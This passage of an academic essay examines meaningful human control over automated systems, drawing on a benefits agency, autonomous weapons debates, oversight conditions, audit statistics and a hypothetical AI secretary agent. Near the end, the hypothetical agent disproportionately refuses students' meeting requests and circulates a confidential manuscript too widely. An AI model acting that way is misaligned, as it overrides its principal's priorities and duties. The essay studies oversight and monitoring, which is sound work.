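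These incentives are real, but their existence doesn't show how often organisations act on them. Wilson and colleagues do not count cases, and they plan to study people in such roles in future work. The harm can also occur without bad intentions. The agency's managers may sincerely believe that the caseworker protects claimants and still have created the kind of role Gaube and colleagues warn of, one with the responsibility to prevent harm but not the power to do it.

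Some approvers do deserve blame. A developer who turns off permission requests, knowing the agent might delete a customer's data, resembles the drunk driver in the discussion of tracing. The developer may be unable to stop the deletion when it happens, but responsibility traces back to the earlier choice. The caseworker made no comparable choice, because the managers set the workload.

### What is the human for?

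Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, thinks that advocates of human control overstate how many problems it can solve. They usually want it for safety, precision, clear responsibility or respect for human dignity, and she argues that the form it should take depends partly on why we want it. A human role that serves one of these aims may do nothing for the others. If safety is the only aim, whether to include a human is a factual question, and she argues that including one is hard to justify when the weapon works better without one.

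She thinks human oversight can be an illusion even when the person has the time and information to decide. Her example is CODE, an American programme to let one person supervise a group of drones. The person draws the search area, confirms each target and accepts the plan of attack. These look like three opportunities for control, but developers test such a weapon together with its operators. If the combination makes too many mistakes, the developers change the display or the training until the operators accept the right answers.

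Davidovic imagines testers who wrongly distrust the software whenever a legitimate target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers remove the misleading information from the display, and the testers then correctly rely on the software more often. The results improve, but it becomes less clear whether the operators are making a decision or only giving the answer the display was built to produce.

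This is a serious objection to treating approval as evidence of control, but better tests can partly answer it. Developers can include cases in which the software is wrong and see whether operators reject its advice. Without such cases, hiding anything that looks like a school bus might produce excellent results until a real one is there. A new display improves operators' control if it leads them to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, but if they accept both, it has only made them more compliant.

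Davidovic also doubts that the operator's distance from the final decision matters morally. She sees no significant difference between choosing one target and describing which targets to attack inside a box drawn on a map, provided the information is equally good. This condition limits her claim considerably, because information about the box can go out of date while the weapon is searching it, as with the munition that circles for hours.

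The benefits agency would have to design a different job for each aim. If the caseworker is meant to prevent errors, the agency should compare the number of wrong suspensions with and without the review. If the aim is to have someone who can fairly answer for the system, the director is a better candidate, because the director can understand and change its design. If claimants have a right to have a person consider their situation, an approval click they never hear about does little for them. A phone call before the suspension would do more, even if it prevented no errors.

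### The case for imperfect review

Human review can reduce harm without catching every error. The caseworker's review lets six people a day, or 1,500 a year, keep their payments, and the errors the caseworker misses are no reason to abandon those people. Gaube and colleagues count error detection as one way in which oversight can be effective. A defender of human review can make this point and still accept the insufficiency argument, which is only that approval isn't enough for control.

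The value of weak review depends on the other safeguards. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check alone blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers stopped only six of the commands it had allowed, so adding them would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%). If one of those six commands would have wiped a hospital's records, the extra review might be worthwhile. Otherwise, the reviewers' time would probably do more good elsewhere. Review can also do harm if managers rely on it and put off repairing the software.

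Organisations can also make review better. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a list of the exact code changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review. Careful people may do both, but it is also plausible that people check more when they have something concrete to look at. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the developers who answered wanted agents whose actions they could limit, observe or reverse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points, training in how to recognise fatigue, and rotating reviewers before their attention fails.

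The best improvement may be to review fewer flags. Suppose the agency can pick out the 100 most doubtful flags each day, and these include 25 of the 30 errors. The caseworker now has almost five minutes per case instead of 48 seconds, which is long enough to look for a good excuse. If they catch 80% of the errors they see, 20 people keep their payments. The caseworker misses five errors and another five are among the flags nobody reviews, so wrong suspensions fall from 24 a day to 10, which is still twice the agency's limit.

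The drawback is that 500 suspensions a day now take effect without a human in the loop. Under a loop model that equates approval with control, this would count as a loss of control, even though fewer than half as many people wrongly lose their payments. The agency might also find the new design harder to defend in court, because the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions could apply to those 500 suspensions.

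## Whether control can hold when no human is watching

In the agency's new design, 500 suspensions a day take effect without anyone looking at them. But people chose the software and decided which flags were doubtful enough to review, and they can change both decisions. If earlier decisions like these can amount to control, the suspensions may be under human control. Philosophers and lawyers have debated this mainly for weapons that choose their targets after launch, where they disagree about whether somebody has to decide shortly before each attack.

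### Asaro and Roorda

The law of war protects civilians and allows force only where it is militarily necessary. In *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, Asaro argues that these principles implicitly require human judgment. He thinks nobody can legitimately give an automated process the authority to start using lethal force. He says a person must make an informed and considered decision about the lives at stake in every use of force, which requires time, training and information as well as a place in the loop. His proposed ban would be unusual in arms control because it would prohibit a way of deciding to attack rather than a type of weapon.

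Soldiers under fire often decide in a hurry and with poor information, so one might argue that a machine might do no worse. Asaro answers that we make allowances for people under stress, but we should not design systems to that lower standard.

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, takes the opposite view, arguing that no rule in the law of war requires a weapon to recognise civilians or to weigh harm against gain. The law concerns the effects of decisions to attack, and people make those decisions. NATO's political council first approves broad sets of targets. Planners then work out what effects the commander needs, select and check particular targets, and compare the available weapons. If a weapon that finds its own targets could not meet the legal standards in a given case, they reject it. The commander assigns a weapon to each target, and the unit given the task goes through similar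 steps in more detail before it attacks. Roorda concludes that states following such a process may lawfully use these weapons in many situations, as long as people still decide when and how to use them.

NATO's procedure suggests a difficulty for this argument. It distinguishes deliberate targeting, where planners already have enough information about a target, from dynamic targeting, where a target turns up during the operation and somebody has to gather more information and get approval before attacking. A weapon that searches for targets after launch also finds them during the operation, but nobody can pause it to ask for approval. Roorda could say that the commander approved the type of target in advance, but that decision is much less specific than the one the procedure normally requires.

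Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require a person close to the attack in space or time, so they reject Asaro's claim that a last-minute decision is always necessary. They also think recognised duties and rules help make people responsible. But they deny that existing procedures are enough, because a procedure can give commanders a duty without making them able to fulfil it.

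They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon:

- how its range, accuracy and explosive power compare with those of weapons that people operate
- whether it can comply with the law in this particular place
- whether the mission might call for closer supervision
- whether the general's staff could switch it off immediately
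- whether the enemy could tamper with its software
- how well its operators have been trained

The tracing condition requires someone to understand the system's effects and that they are answerable for them. A commander could follow the procedure and answer all six questions but still fail both parts of this condition, because several answers could be wrong and people who rely on computers may feel less responsible for the results.

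### Wood's argument for weapons off the loop

Wood (2026) defends a position close to Roorda's but starts from the idea of control instead of the law. His argument has five premises:

1. Control over a weapon does not have to last until it hits something. People who lay anti-tank mines or fire long-range artillery can control these weapons even though they cannot call them back.
2. Machines do not decide anything. They carry out processes under rules that people set.
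3. People can restrict these processes in advance so that only a narrow range of results is possible.
4. If the users of a weapon understand it well enough to foresee its results reasonably and to restrict them, it extends their will.
5. A weapon that extends its user's will is under meaningful human control, even if it sometimes hits the wrong target.

It follows that a weapon can be under meaningful human control when nobody can guide or stop it. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "firing loop", in which a weapon carries out its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people set them. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop.

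Most of Wood's evidence is for the third premise. Hardware sets some limits, since a weapon carrying one grenade cannot bring down a tall building. Commanders can also choose the place and time of an attack, have the weapon deactivate itself after an hour, and set the conditions under which it fires. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that recognises vehicles by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Commanders could keep it away from building sites, use it at night when civilians are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery, or require a camera to confirm the target as well. On soft ground, where even tanks cause little vibration, they could switch off the vibration sensor.

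Where a weapon is used can matter more than how good it is. If a weapon cannot tell tanks from bulldozers, 5% of its possible targets are civilian in an area with 19 tanks and one bulldozer. Next to a building site with five tanks and 15 bulldozers, 75% of its possible targets are civilian.

The first premise is also convincing. As Wood points out, strictly requiring direct control over each attack would rule out missile defences that few people object to. The second premise supports his conclusion less than he suggests. Even if a weapon never decides anything, the commander may not know which vehicle it will hit, just as someone who tosses a coin doesn't know how it will land.

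The main weakness is that the last two premises fit poorly with another of Wood's examples, in which someone fires a gun blindly into the air. Wood holds that this person has meaningful control over the gun and uses it with gross negligence, although they do not control where the bullets land. Otherwise, he argues, we would have to say that a gust of wind destroys control. But the fourth premise requires users to reasonably foresee the results, and someone firing blindly can foresee very little. We can also reject his conclusion without saying that wind destroys control. A marksman whose bullet drifts by a centimetre still controls where it lands to within a centimetre, whereas the person firing into the air doesn't control this even to within a street. Control over the gun alone would do little to reassure people who worry about autonomous weapons, because they mostly want to know who might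 be hit.

### The forgetful man and his thermostat

Wood also thinks the tracking condition is too strict, because we control many things that cannot respond to moral reasons. Suppose his office has a smart thermostat that learns what temperature feels right to him. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to visit and may fall ill if the room is cold. Wood is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature. He could have changed the setting that morning but forgot. In his view, the thermostat was under his control all along, and he failed in his duty to his colleague.

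This is not a clear counterexample, because the system that has to track reasons includes Wood as well as the thermostat. He knows his colleague's health is a reason to heat the room, and he could have acted on it. Fischer and Ravizza's theory does not require people to act on every reason they recognise, so a lapse of memory doesn't show that he and the thermostat are unresponsive to reasons. Suppose instead that the colleague arrives unexpectedly at noon, when nobody can change the setting. Then nothing in the system can respond to her illness, and the temperature does seem to be out of Wood's control.

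Wood's criticism is fairer when it concerns how Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their condition to weapons. They object that current robots cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires. Wood replies that the law doesn't require weapons to do this. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own definition, the condition should apply to the robot together with the people who use it. If planners send the robot only to places where it will meet nothing but tanks, the whole system may respond well to the reasons for sparing civilians.

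But planners can respond only to reasons they can foresee. Wood accepts that these weapons can be used responsibly only within narrow limits on area and time. His argument is therefore much stronger for a weapon that searches an empty valley for ten minutes than for one that circles over a region for nine hours. He also excludes weapons that continue to learn after launch, since users could not know what rules the weapons would come to follow.

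He also assumes that states and soldiers act in good faith, because rules would make no difference to anyone else. But rules can influence others too if they expect checks. Many people obey speed limits partly because they expect the police to check, and inspections could similarly restrain a state that would otherwise break the rules.

Wood contrasts weapons that extend a user's will with systems to which people "offload" their will. His main example is software that recommends targets. An analyst who defers to its recommendations may approve every attack without controlling any, whereas a commander who carefully plans the use of an off-the-loop weapon has considered the targets, the bystanders and the risks. The comparison shows that moving a person further from the attack does not always reduce their control, though it is a little unfair because it sets a careless analyst against a careful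 commander. Commanders can also defer to software when they choose an area.

### Planning and design together

The philosopher Steven Umbrello argues that military planning and weapon design can together provide control, though neither is enough alone. To illustrate control at the operational level, he uses an air strike described by the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a pilot attacks a military compound at night in heavy rain. Before take-off, other people identify the target, estimate the harm to civilians, and recommend GPS-guided bombs. Once the pilot is within range, the onboard computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot authorises the release without ever seeing the target.

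Umbrello concludes that the pilot adds little control and that we should look for control in the military organisation. A "fully" autonomous aircraft on the same mission would also be constrained, because the plan would already have fixed its target, weapons and area.

At the design level, he adopts tracking and tracing as requirements for engineers. He wants the people who plan operations to join the design teams, because planners need to know how a weapon behaves to choose one sensibly, and engineers need to know the rules and aims it has to serve to build a suitable one. If the weapon then kills more civilians than the plan allowed for, investigators can look for the fault in both the plan and the design.

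The air strike supports Umbrello's conclusion only because the pilot can't see anything. On a clear morning, a pilot might notice a school bus at the gate and turn back, so replacing the pilot with a machine would remove a safeguard. Umbrello admits that operational planning may similarly not be enough for robots on the ground, because their situations often change after planning has ended, and he relies on better design to make up for this. He also suggests that regulators treat air, ground and naval weapons differently instead of banning autonomy as such.

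Tracing requires a single person with the relevant understanding, but the members of an organisation can together know everything they need to without any one of them knowing it all. Dividing the work among planners, lawyers, engineers and pilots makes such a person harder to find, so combining the two levels helps only if somebody's job is to understand both.

### Three tasks for a human

Amoroso and Tamburrini leave much less room for weapons that nobody supervises. They give people three tasks.

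The human's first role is to be a "fail-safe actor", who prevents a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Few people would make these mistakes. A weapon could therefore make fewer errors than soldiers overall and still make some that a soldier would have caught.

The second task is to be an "accountability attractor", so that a court can fairly punish someone for a war crime. Conviction usually requires proof of knowledge or intent. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if they can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave it and would not occur otherwise. To be confident of this control, a commander must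 believe that the real battlefield resembles the one they had in mind. This becomes harder to believe as time passes and other soldiers and machines react. After a disaster, the commander could plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen what the weapon did. Making the state pay compensation would help repair the harm, but it would not condemn the person who caused it, as criminal law does.

The third task is to be a "moral agency enactor", who ensures that decisions about people's lives come from someone capable of moral choice. Human Rights Watch similarly opposes these weapons because a machine cannot understand the value of a human life. But neither can an artillery shell, so the objection has to be that no human considered the people the weapon selected. Whether anyone did may depend on how precisely someone described the target beforehand. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect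 for human dignity* treats it as an open question whether such weapons could meet a basic standard of respect. Amoroso and Tamburrini think some limited forms of autonomous targeting could.

Critics object to the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, which places control in the planning stage. They argue that it may work for targets that planners have already found and mapped but doesn't help much with targets that appear later. They also argue that it separates a state's duty to protect civilians from its ability to do so once the weapon is in the air.

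Their own proposal uses the five levels of control that they adapted from Sharkey. By default, a human must either select the targets (level 1) or choose among those a program suggests (level 2). States could agree on exceptions for particular uses:

| Use of the weapon | Control required |
|---|---|
| Defence against incoming missiles and other objects | A human supervises and can abort (level 4) |
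| Attacks on targets that people selected during planning | A human confirms that nothing relevant has changed (level 3) |
| Attacks on people or inhabited targets where no civilians are present, such as on the high seas | A human approves each target (level 3) |
| Weapons that circle, learn or operate in swarms | Usually level 1 or 2 |
| Attacks without further human involvement (level 5) | Not allowed, unless the area and time are extremely limited |

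The exception in the last row brings Amoroso and Tamburrini closer to Wood than their three tasks suggest. The British Brimstone missile shows how small the difference may be. If an operator fires several missiles at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, Amoroso and Tamburrini say that the operator chose the targets. But Brimstone can also search a box on the map and attack what it finds there. They treat this as a borderline case and would not exempt it from the default, because the missile picks the targets instead of the operator. An earlier version that could only work by itself did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let people select targets with a laser.

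The remaining disagreement is largely about who bears the burden of proof. Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid a use until states have agreed that it is safe enough, whereas Wood would leave much more to competent commanders. He has a good argument against the claim that control always requires a human decision just before an attack, but it depends on commanders knowing what their weapons can do. A strict default makes sense where we have little evidence that they know this.

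### Two cases

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe two cases that test what it means for a commander to know a weapon. In the first, a commander is fully aware that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the law of war, but she uses it in an unlawful attack and gains the military advantage she wanted. They find that she satisfies tracing, since she understands the weapon and is clearly to blame. They also find that the weapon satisfies tracking, because although it ignores many moral reasons, it responds to her reasons and to the features of the battlefield that matter for her plan.

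In the second case, nobody intends harm. The programmers know the weapon's limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the important decisions. The commanders accept this responsibility but have too little training and overestimate the weapon. Tracing requires both an understanding of the weapon and an acceptance of responsibility, and each group has only one of these. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control and that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

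The same thing could happen at the benefits agency. The developers know the software ignores hospital stays and assume the managers allow for this. The managers know they are responsible for wrong suspensions but believe the software checks for excuses.

Assuming that nobody can intervene after launch in either case, the four conceptions give these verdicts:

| Conception | Unlawful commander | Divided knowledge |
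|---|---|---|
| Reasons-based account | Under control, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Not under control |
| Loop models | Off the loop | Off the loop |
| Control-theoretic account | Control over the military result, but not over harm to civilians | No reliable control over either |
| Appropriate human judgment | Probably met, though she judged wrongly | Not met |

Loop models cannot distinguish the two cases, because the people occupy the same positions in both. If commanders had to approve each target, both cases would become "in the loop", even though the commanders in the second case would still misunderstand what they were approving.

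On the control-theoretic account, whether the commander has control in the first case depends on which variable is chosen. She gets the military result she wants, but a single success doesn't show that she could get it reliably, and nothing keeps civilian deaths within limits. In the second case, the commanders expect the wrong results and cannot correct the weapon in flight. If they received honest reports after each mission, they might learn the weapon's limits and gain control over later missions, whether or not anyone felt responsible.

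By the American standard, the unlawful commander could exercise appropriate judgment, since she had the relevant facts and chose to ignore their moral importance. Her attack violated the law of war, and her weapon might never have passed a legal review, but she had the opportunity to judge. The commanders in the second case lacked that opportunity because they thought their weapon was better than it was, though they may have considered every launch carefully.

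The second case also shows a weakness in tracing. Suppose one programmer realises that people could rightly blame her for what the weapon does. She now has both kinds of understanding, which satisfies the condition on a literal reading. But the commanders still overestimate the weapon and will use it in the wrong places. Her new sense of responsibility helps only if she can warn or stop them, so the definition should explicitly include this ability.

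### Is the commander's weapon really under control?

The verdict on the unlawful commander is hard to reconcile with the definition of tracking, which refers to the moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Danger to civilians is surely one of those reasons, and it did not change what the weapon did. Yet for self-driving cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put society's traffic rules above a driver's own interpretation of them. By the same reasoning, a weapon should follow the law of war even if its commander would rather ignore it.

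Their motive for this verdict is understandable. The commander is plainly guilty, and on the theory behind their account, people are responsible only for what they control, so she might seem to have an excuse if the weapon was out of control. But she has no more excuse than the drunk driver, because she knew what the weapon would do when she launched it. Tracing therefore leads to her even if tracking fails, and we can reverse the verdict on control without creating a responsibility gap.

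Whether Veluwenkamp's normative reading of tracking reverses the verdict depends on how much responsiveness we require. The commander is part of the system, and on Fischer and Ravizza's moderate standard she needs only some capacity to act on the moral reasons she recognises. She recognised the danger to civilians but went ahead. If she would have cancelled the attack on learning that there was an orphanage in the target area, she and the weapon together may pass this test at the moment of launch. An ordinary murderer can pass it in the same way. We could then keep the verdict without pretending that her aims were good reasons.

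Her control would cover only the launch, however. If a bus full of children drives into the area ten minutes later, neither she nor the weapon can respond. If we require the attack to change whenever the danger to civilians is sufficient reason to change it, the system fails that requirement from the start, because the danger was already sufficient and she attacked anyway.

If a treaty required meaningful human control in the sense that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply to this commander, it would not exclude her weapon, and civilians would have to rely on the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. The strict normative standard would exclude the weapon, but we would then have to say that an attack that went exactly as its commander planned was not under meaningful human control.

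## Whether operational oversight can satisfy tracking and tracing

The commander's weapon cannot respond to a bus full of children because nobody can correct it after launch. Most civilian systems run for months or years, and people can monitor them, correct their mistakes and change their settings. Such operational oversight might itself satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions, or it might only help a system satisfy them or provide evidence that it does.

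### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. In their view, an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that isn't connected to anything provides no causal power.
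- **Epistemic access:** The overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** The overseer can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. People lack self-control if they are severely short of sleep, or if the job is so dull that their minds inevitably wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** The overseer wants to reduce risks while giving due weight to other interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could have plenty of power and knowledge and use both to make the results less fair.

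Sterz and colleagues consider the first three conditions sufficient for moral responsibility, so on their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They call an overseer effective without qualification if that person is effective enough for the setting, but they leave open how much is enough.

Someone can meet all four conditions in a fraction of a second, as when a factory worker realises that a robot is about to injure a colleague and hits the stop button by reflex. The operator who fires a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on also acts by reflex, but does not know what is happening at the target. This operator lacks epistemic access rather than time to think about pressing the button.

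Each condition contributes something to tracking and something to tracing:

| Condition | Contribution to tracking | Contribution to tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The process can change when a person sees a reason to change it | Someone who foresees a harm has the means to prevent it |
| Epistemic access | The process can take account of facts that the software misses | Someone understands much of what the system can do and cause |
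| Self-control | The person's judgment reliably leads to action | We can fairly expect the person to act on what they understand |
| Fitting intentions | The person responds to the right reasons | The person has a motive to prevent harm |

### What an effective overseer may still lack

Suppose the benefits agency appoints a supervisor who can block any suspension and see each claimant's whole file. She is alert and wants to protect people who are entitled to their money. She meets all four conditions, but the agency's system could still fail both tracking and tracing.

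Tracing could fail because, although she understands the system, she doesn't realize that she is answerable for the suspensions. She believes that she only advises the director, who will answer for every one. Sterz and colleagues would still count her as morally responsible, since none of their conditions requires her to know that others may hold her to account. They treat accountability as a feature of the working environment that can help or hinder oversight. People may pay closer attention if they expect to explain their decisions, but they may stop overruling the software if they have to file a report each time.

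Tracking could fail even when the supervisor has epistemic access, because it also depends on what would happen if things were different. Suppose a nurse happens to phone and tells her that a claimant is in hospital. She then knows enough to decide this case correctly, but without the call the payment would have stopped. The agency got the right result by luck, much like the viewer who concluded from old footage that Federer had won.

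What she is supposed to look for also matters. If her job is to find cases of mistaken identity, she could do it perfectly without ever considering anyone's excuse. In the agency's latest design, 500 of the 600 suspensions take effect without anyone looking at them.

Requiring the operator to recognise every relevant reason in every case, even as circumstances change, would avoid these problems. But this would make tracking part of her job description without explaining how she could achieve it.

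An effective overseer isn't always necessary for meaningful human control either. An engineer who finished work on a system a year ago can satisfy the tracing condition, and a self-driving car in a dedicated lane may respond well to the few reasons that arise there without anyone supervising it.

### What 300 clean audits can show

Tracking also has to be demonstrable. The agency could try to demonstrate it by picking 300 past decisions at random and investigating each one thoroughly. Suppose it finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the audits are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, we set this probability to 5%:

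(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The upper bound is therefore about 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such sets of audits would find no failures. Dividing 3 by the number of audits quickly gives nearly the same answer.

In the agency's latest design, five of the 500 unreviewed suspensions each day are wrong, or 1%. An audit of 300 of them would find three wrong suspensions on average, but about 5% of the time it would find none. The agency's limit is five wrong suspensions for every 600 flags, or 0.83%. Even an audit that found none wrong among 300 wouldn't show with 95% confidence that the agency meets this limit, because that would take 358 suspensions with none wrong.

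The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only half, the upper bound doubles to about 2%. If they and the software use the same database, which records only whether people attended, they will never find an excuse that the software ignored.

Even perfect auditors could miss rare mistakes, because they check only a sample of cases. Suppose one in 1,000 flagged claimants was in hospital on the day of the appointment, and the software wrongly suspends all of those in hospital but makes no other mistakes. The probability that a random sample of 300 flagged claimants includes none of them is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. The audit would probably find no mistakes, even though the software never responds to a hospital stay.

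Suppose there is an epidemic, and 5% of flagged claimants are in hospital. The same software now wrongly suspends 30 people a day. The audit's estimate of the failure rate was right for cases like those in its sample, but the cases have since changed. Tracking concerns this kind of change. A larger sample would have been more likely to include the few claimants who were already in hospital, but no sample of past cases can include circumstances that have not yet arisen. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly warn that probabilistic guarantees about a system's results may not hold in the real world.

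### Testing altered cases

Another kind of test deliberately changes the facts. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain tracking with a thermometer, whose mercury should rise when the room gets warmer but stay where it is when only the humidity changes. A good test therefore includes both relevant and irrelevant changes.

The agency could take 100 real cases in which someone missed an appointment without an excuse, and make two copies of each. One copy would add a hospital stay, which should prevent the suspension, and the other would change only the claimant's surname, which should make no difference. If the software suspends payments in all the copies, it ignores hospital stays. This test would reveal the fault that 300 random audits would probably miss.

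The test should include the people in the process as well as the software. The agency could put altered cases in the caseworker's queue unannounced, as long as no real payments depend on them. The agency would also have to check how information reaches the system, because typing "in hospital" into a file shows how the software responds to a recorded hospital stay, but not whether anyone would record it.

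Testers can't try every combination of facts about a claimant, since even ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 combinations. The importance of one fact can also depend on the others. Baum and colleagues adopt this view from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who holds that the same fact can be a reason for an action in one situation and against it in another. For example, being in hospital excuses someone who missed an interview across town, but perhaps not someone whose interviewer came to the ward. A system could respond correctly to each fact separately and still get this combination wrong.

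Testers can also only test changes they have thought of, so altered cases show how a system responds to reasons that people have already identified. The agency also needs random audits, which can reveal problems nobody was looking for, and should repeat both when the software or its surroundings change.

### Turning the conditions into design requirements

Engineers need to know what to build as well as how to test it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues made an early attempt to translate tracking and tracing into four properties that a system of people and AI should have:

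1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", which covers the situations where it is able to operate and morally ought to, and it stays within this domain.
2. The people and the AI have compatible representations of the task, their surroundings and each other's abilities.
3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

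A hammer illustrates the first property, since people can use it as a weapon but should not. The second property matters for software that assesses job applicants. If the employer and the applicants mean different things by "creativity", and the software measures something else, it may select people for a quality the employer doesn't want.

Under the third property, nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The caseworker has the authority to refuse any suspension but can't recognise the wrong ones, so the agency violates this rule.

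Under the fourth property, people who make morally important decisions about a system should be aware of their responsibility when they make them, and investigators should be able to link any result to the human decisions behind it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. The extra demand seems worthwhile, because without such links it may be impossible to show that tracing holds. They claim only that the four properties support tracking and tracing, and they don't think a simple yes-or-no check can establish whether a system stays within its moral domain.

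Calvert tried to combine later work into a framework for any autonomous system. He reviewed research on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, compared meaningful human control with five related ideas, and derived general principles. His framework divides a system into parts and connects them to people and processes at different distances from the technology. One principle is to consider distal as well as proximal influences. In the benefits agency, this would mean looking at the legislators and developers as well as the caseworker.

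Calvert also describes a method he and his colleagues developed earlier to score tracing in automated driving. It estimates how far each person involved can exercise meaningful control over the car. The score could help a manufacturer find a weak point, such as drivers who don't understand the automation. But tracking and tracing are both necessary, so a high score for one can't make up for failing the other. Adding up different people's scores would also be a mistake, because one person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition.

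### Feeling in control

A simple way to measure control is to ask people whether they have it. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared such answers with people's behaviour. Their 24 participants, from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology, steered a simulated car along a two-lane road at a fixed speed and overtook slower traffic. In eight trials, the car partly steered itself. Each time, the automation failed without warning and the car headed for a motorcyclist, so the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash.

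In four of these trials, the driver and the automation could turn the steering wheel at the same time. In the other four, the automation released the wheel when the driver applied enough force, and resumed steering after the driver stopped. After each trial, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed with seven statements, such as that they had enough control or that the car had understood their intentions.

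George and colleagues predicted 15 relationships between the drivers' behaviour and their ratings, but confirmed only one. The more the driver and the automation pulled the wheel in different directions, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. A second relationship was statistically significant but the opposite of what they predicted, as drivers felt more in control when they reacted more slowly to the failure. With 15 tests at the usual 5% level, we would expect about one significant result by chance if none of the relationships were real. The first result (p = 0.001) remains significant after correcting for the number of tests, but the second (p = 0.014) does not. With only 24 drivers, the experiment may also have missed some real relationships.

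The confirmed result doesn't mean that the car understood the driver, because its automation followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to the driver. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers feel understood by reducing the force on the steering wheel, without making the automation more responsive to their reasons. George and colleagues caution that drivers who feel in control may have little ability to influence the outcome.

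The behavioural measurements are more relevant to tracking because they show whether the driver and car together responded to the motorcyclist. When both could steer at once, they stayed further from a collision, measured by the shortest time remaining before one would have occurred. Drivers also seemed to react faster, but the researchers detected reactions differently in the two kinds of trial, which may explain part of the difference.

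Drivers felt responsible in both kinds of trial. The researchers had told all of them beforehand to intervene if the automation behaved unsafely, so we can't tell how they would have felt without this instruction. If people readily accept responsibility when someone assigns it to them, organisations may find it easy to meet the part of tracing that concerns answerability without giving people any more ability to prevent harm.

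### The secretary agent

Reviewing individual decisions works poorly for AI agents that take many small steps. If a person approves every step, the agent saves them little work, but if they check only the overall results, they may discover a problem too late. Baum and colleagues therefore argue that people also need anticipatory oversight, in which they set and revise the conditions under which an agent acts.

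In their example, the head of a research group has an AI agent that handles dozens of items an hour. It declines some meeting requests, and each refusal has a good explanation, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled her calendar. Over a week, the agent turns away mostly students, although supervising them is one of her most important duties.

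Suppose 12 students and 28 other people ask for meetings, and the agent declines nine of the students and seven of the others. An auditor who checked the 16 refusals one by one could find all of them reasonable. After checking 300 refusals over several months and finding none unreasonable, the auditor could calculate an upper bound of 1% on the rate of unreasonable refusals. The agent would still be declining 75% of the students and 25% of everyone else, and somebody would have to compare the groups to notice the difference.

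The same can happen with confidential work. There may be a good reason each time the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who asked for it, but after half a dozen such messages, the manuscript has circulated more widely than her duty of confidentiality allows.

A human secretary might see the problem without instructions. Baum and colleagues point out that managers can rely on a secretary's professional training and knowledge of the organisation, and can ask whether the secretary understands why something matters. Managers can't rely on any of this with an AI agent, so they have to state their broader reasons.

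### A normative agenda and its revisions

Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a normative agenda. It typically has four kinds of content, which the research group's agenda might fill in as follows:

- **Purposes** specify what the agent should pursue and what takes priority. For example, it should keep the calendar manageable, but supervision comes before interviews.
- **Authorisation boundaries** specify what it may do. It may decline meetings but may not send anyone an unpublished manuscript.
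- **Considerations** are the values and duties that should guide it when the rules don't settle a case, such as the head's duty to support her students.
- **Escalation triggers** specify when it must hand a decision back. It might have to ask before it declines the same student twice in a month.

The agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Designers can train the agent to respond to the reasons in the agenda. They can also build limits into the way the agent makes decisions, or restrict it from outside, for example by blocking attachments. Baum and colleagues expect these methods to work best together.

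People then repeat a cycle of specification, runtime and inspection. The head writes the agenda and perhaps tries it out in simulated runs. The agent acts on it, and she examines the results for patterns as well as individual mistakes. When she sees how many students the agent has turned away, she may realise that she had assumed supervision would take priority but never written this down. She then revises the agenda.

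If the agent handles 30 items an hour for 40 hours a week, the head would need ten hours to read all 1,200 items at 30 seconds each. She therefore needs summaries that compare groups and show changes over time. She also needs to inspect often enough, because at nine wrongful refusals a week, a month's delay means that about 36 students' requests are wrongly refused before she notices.

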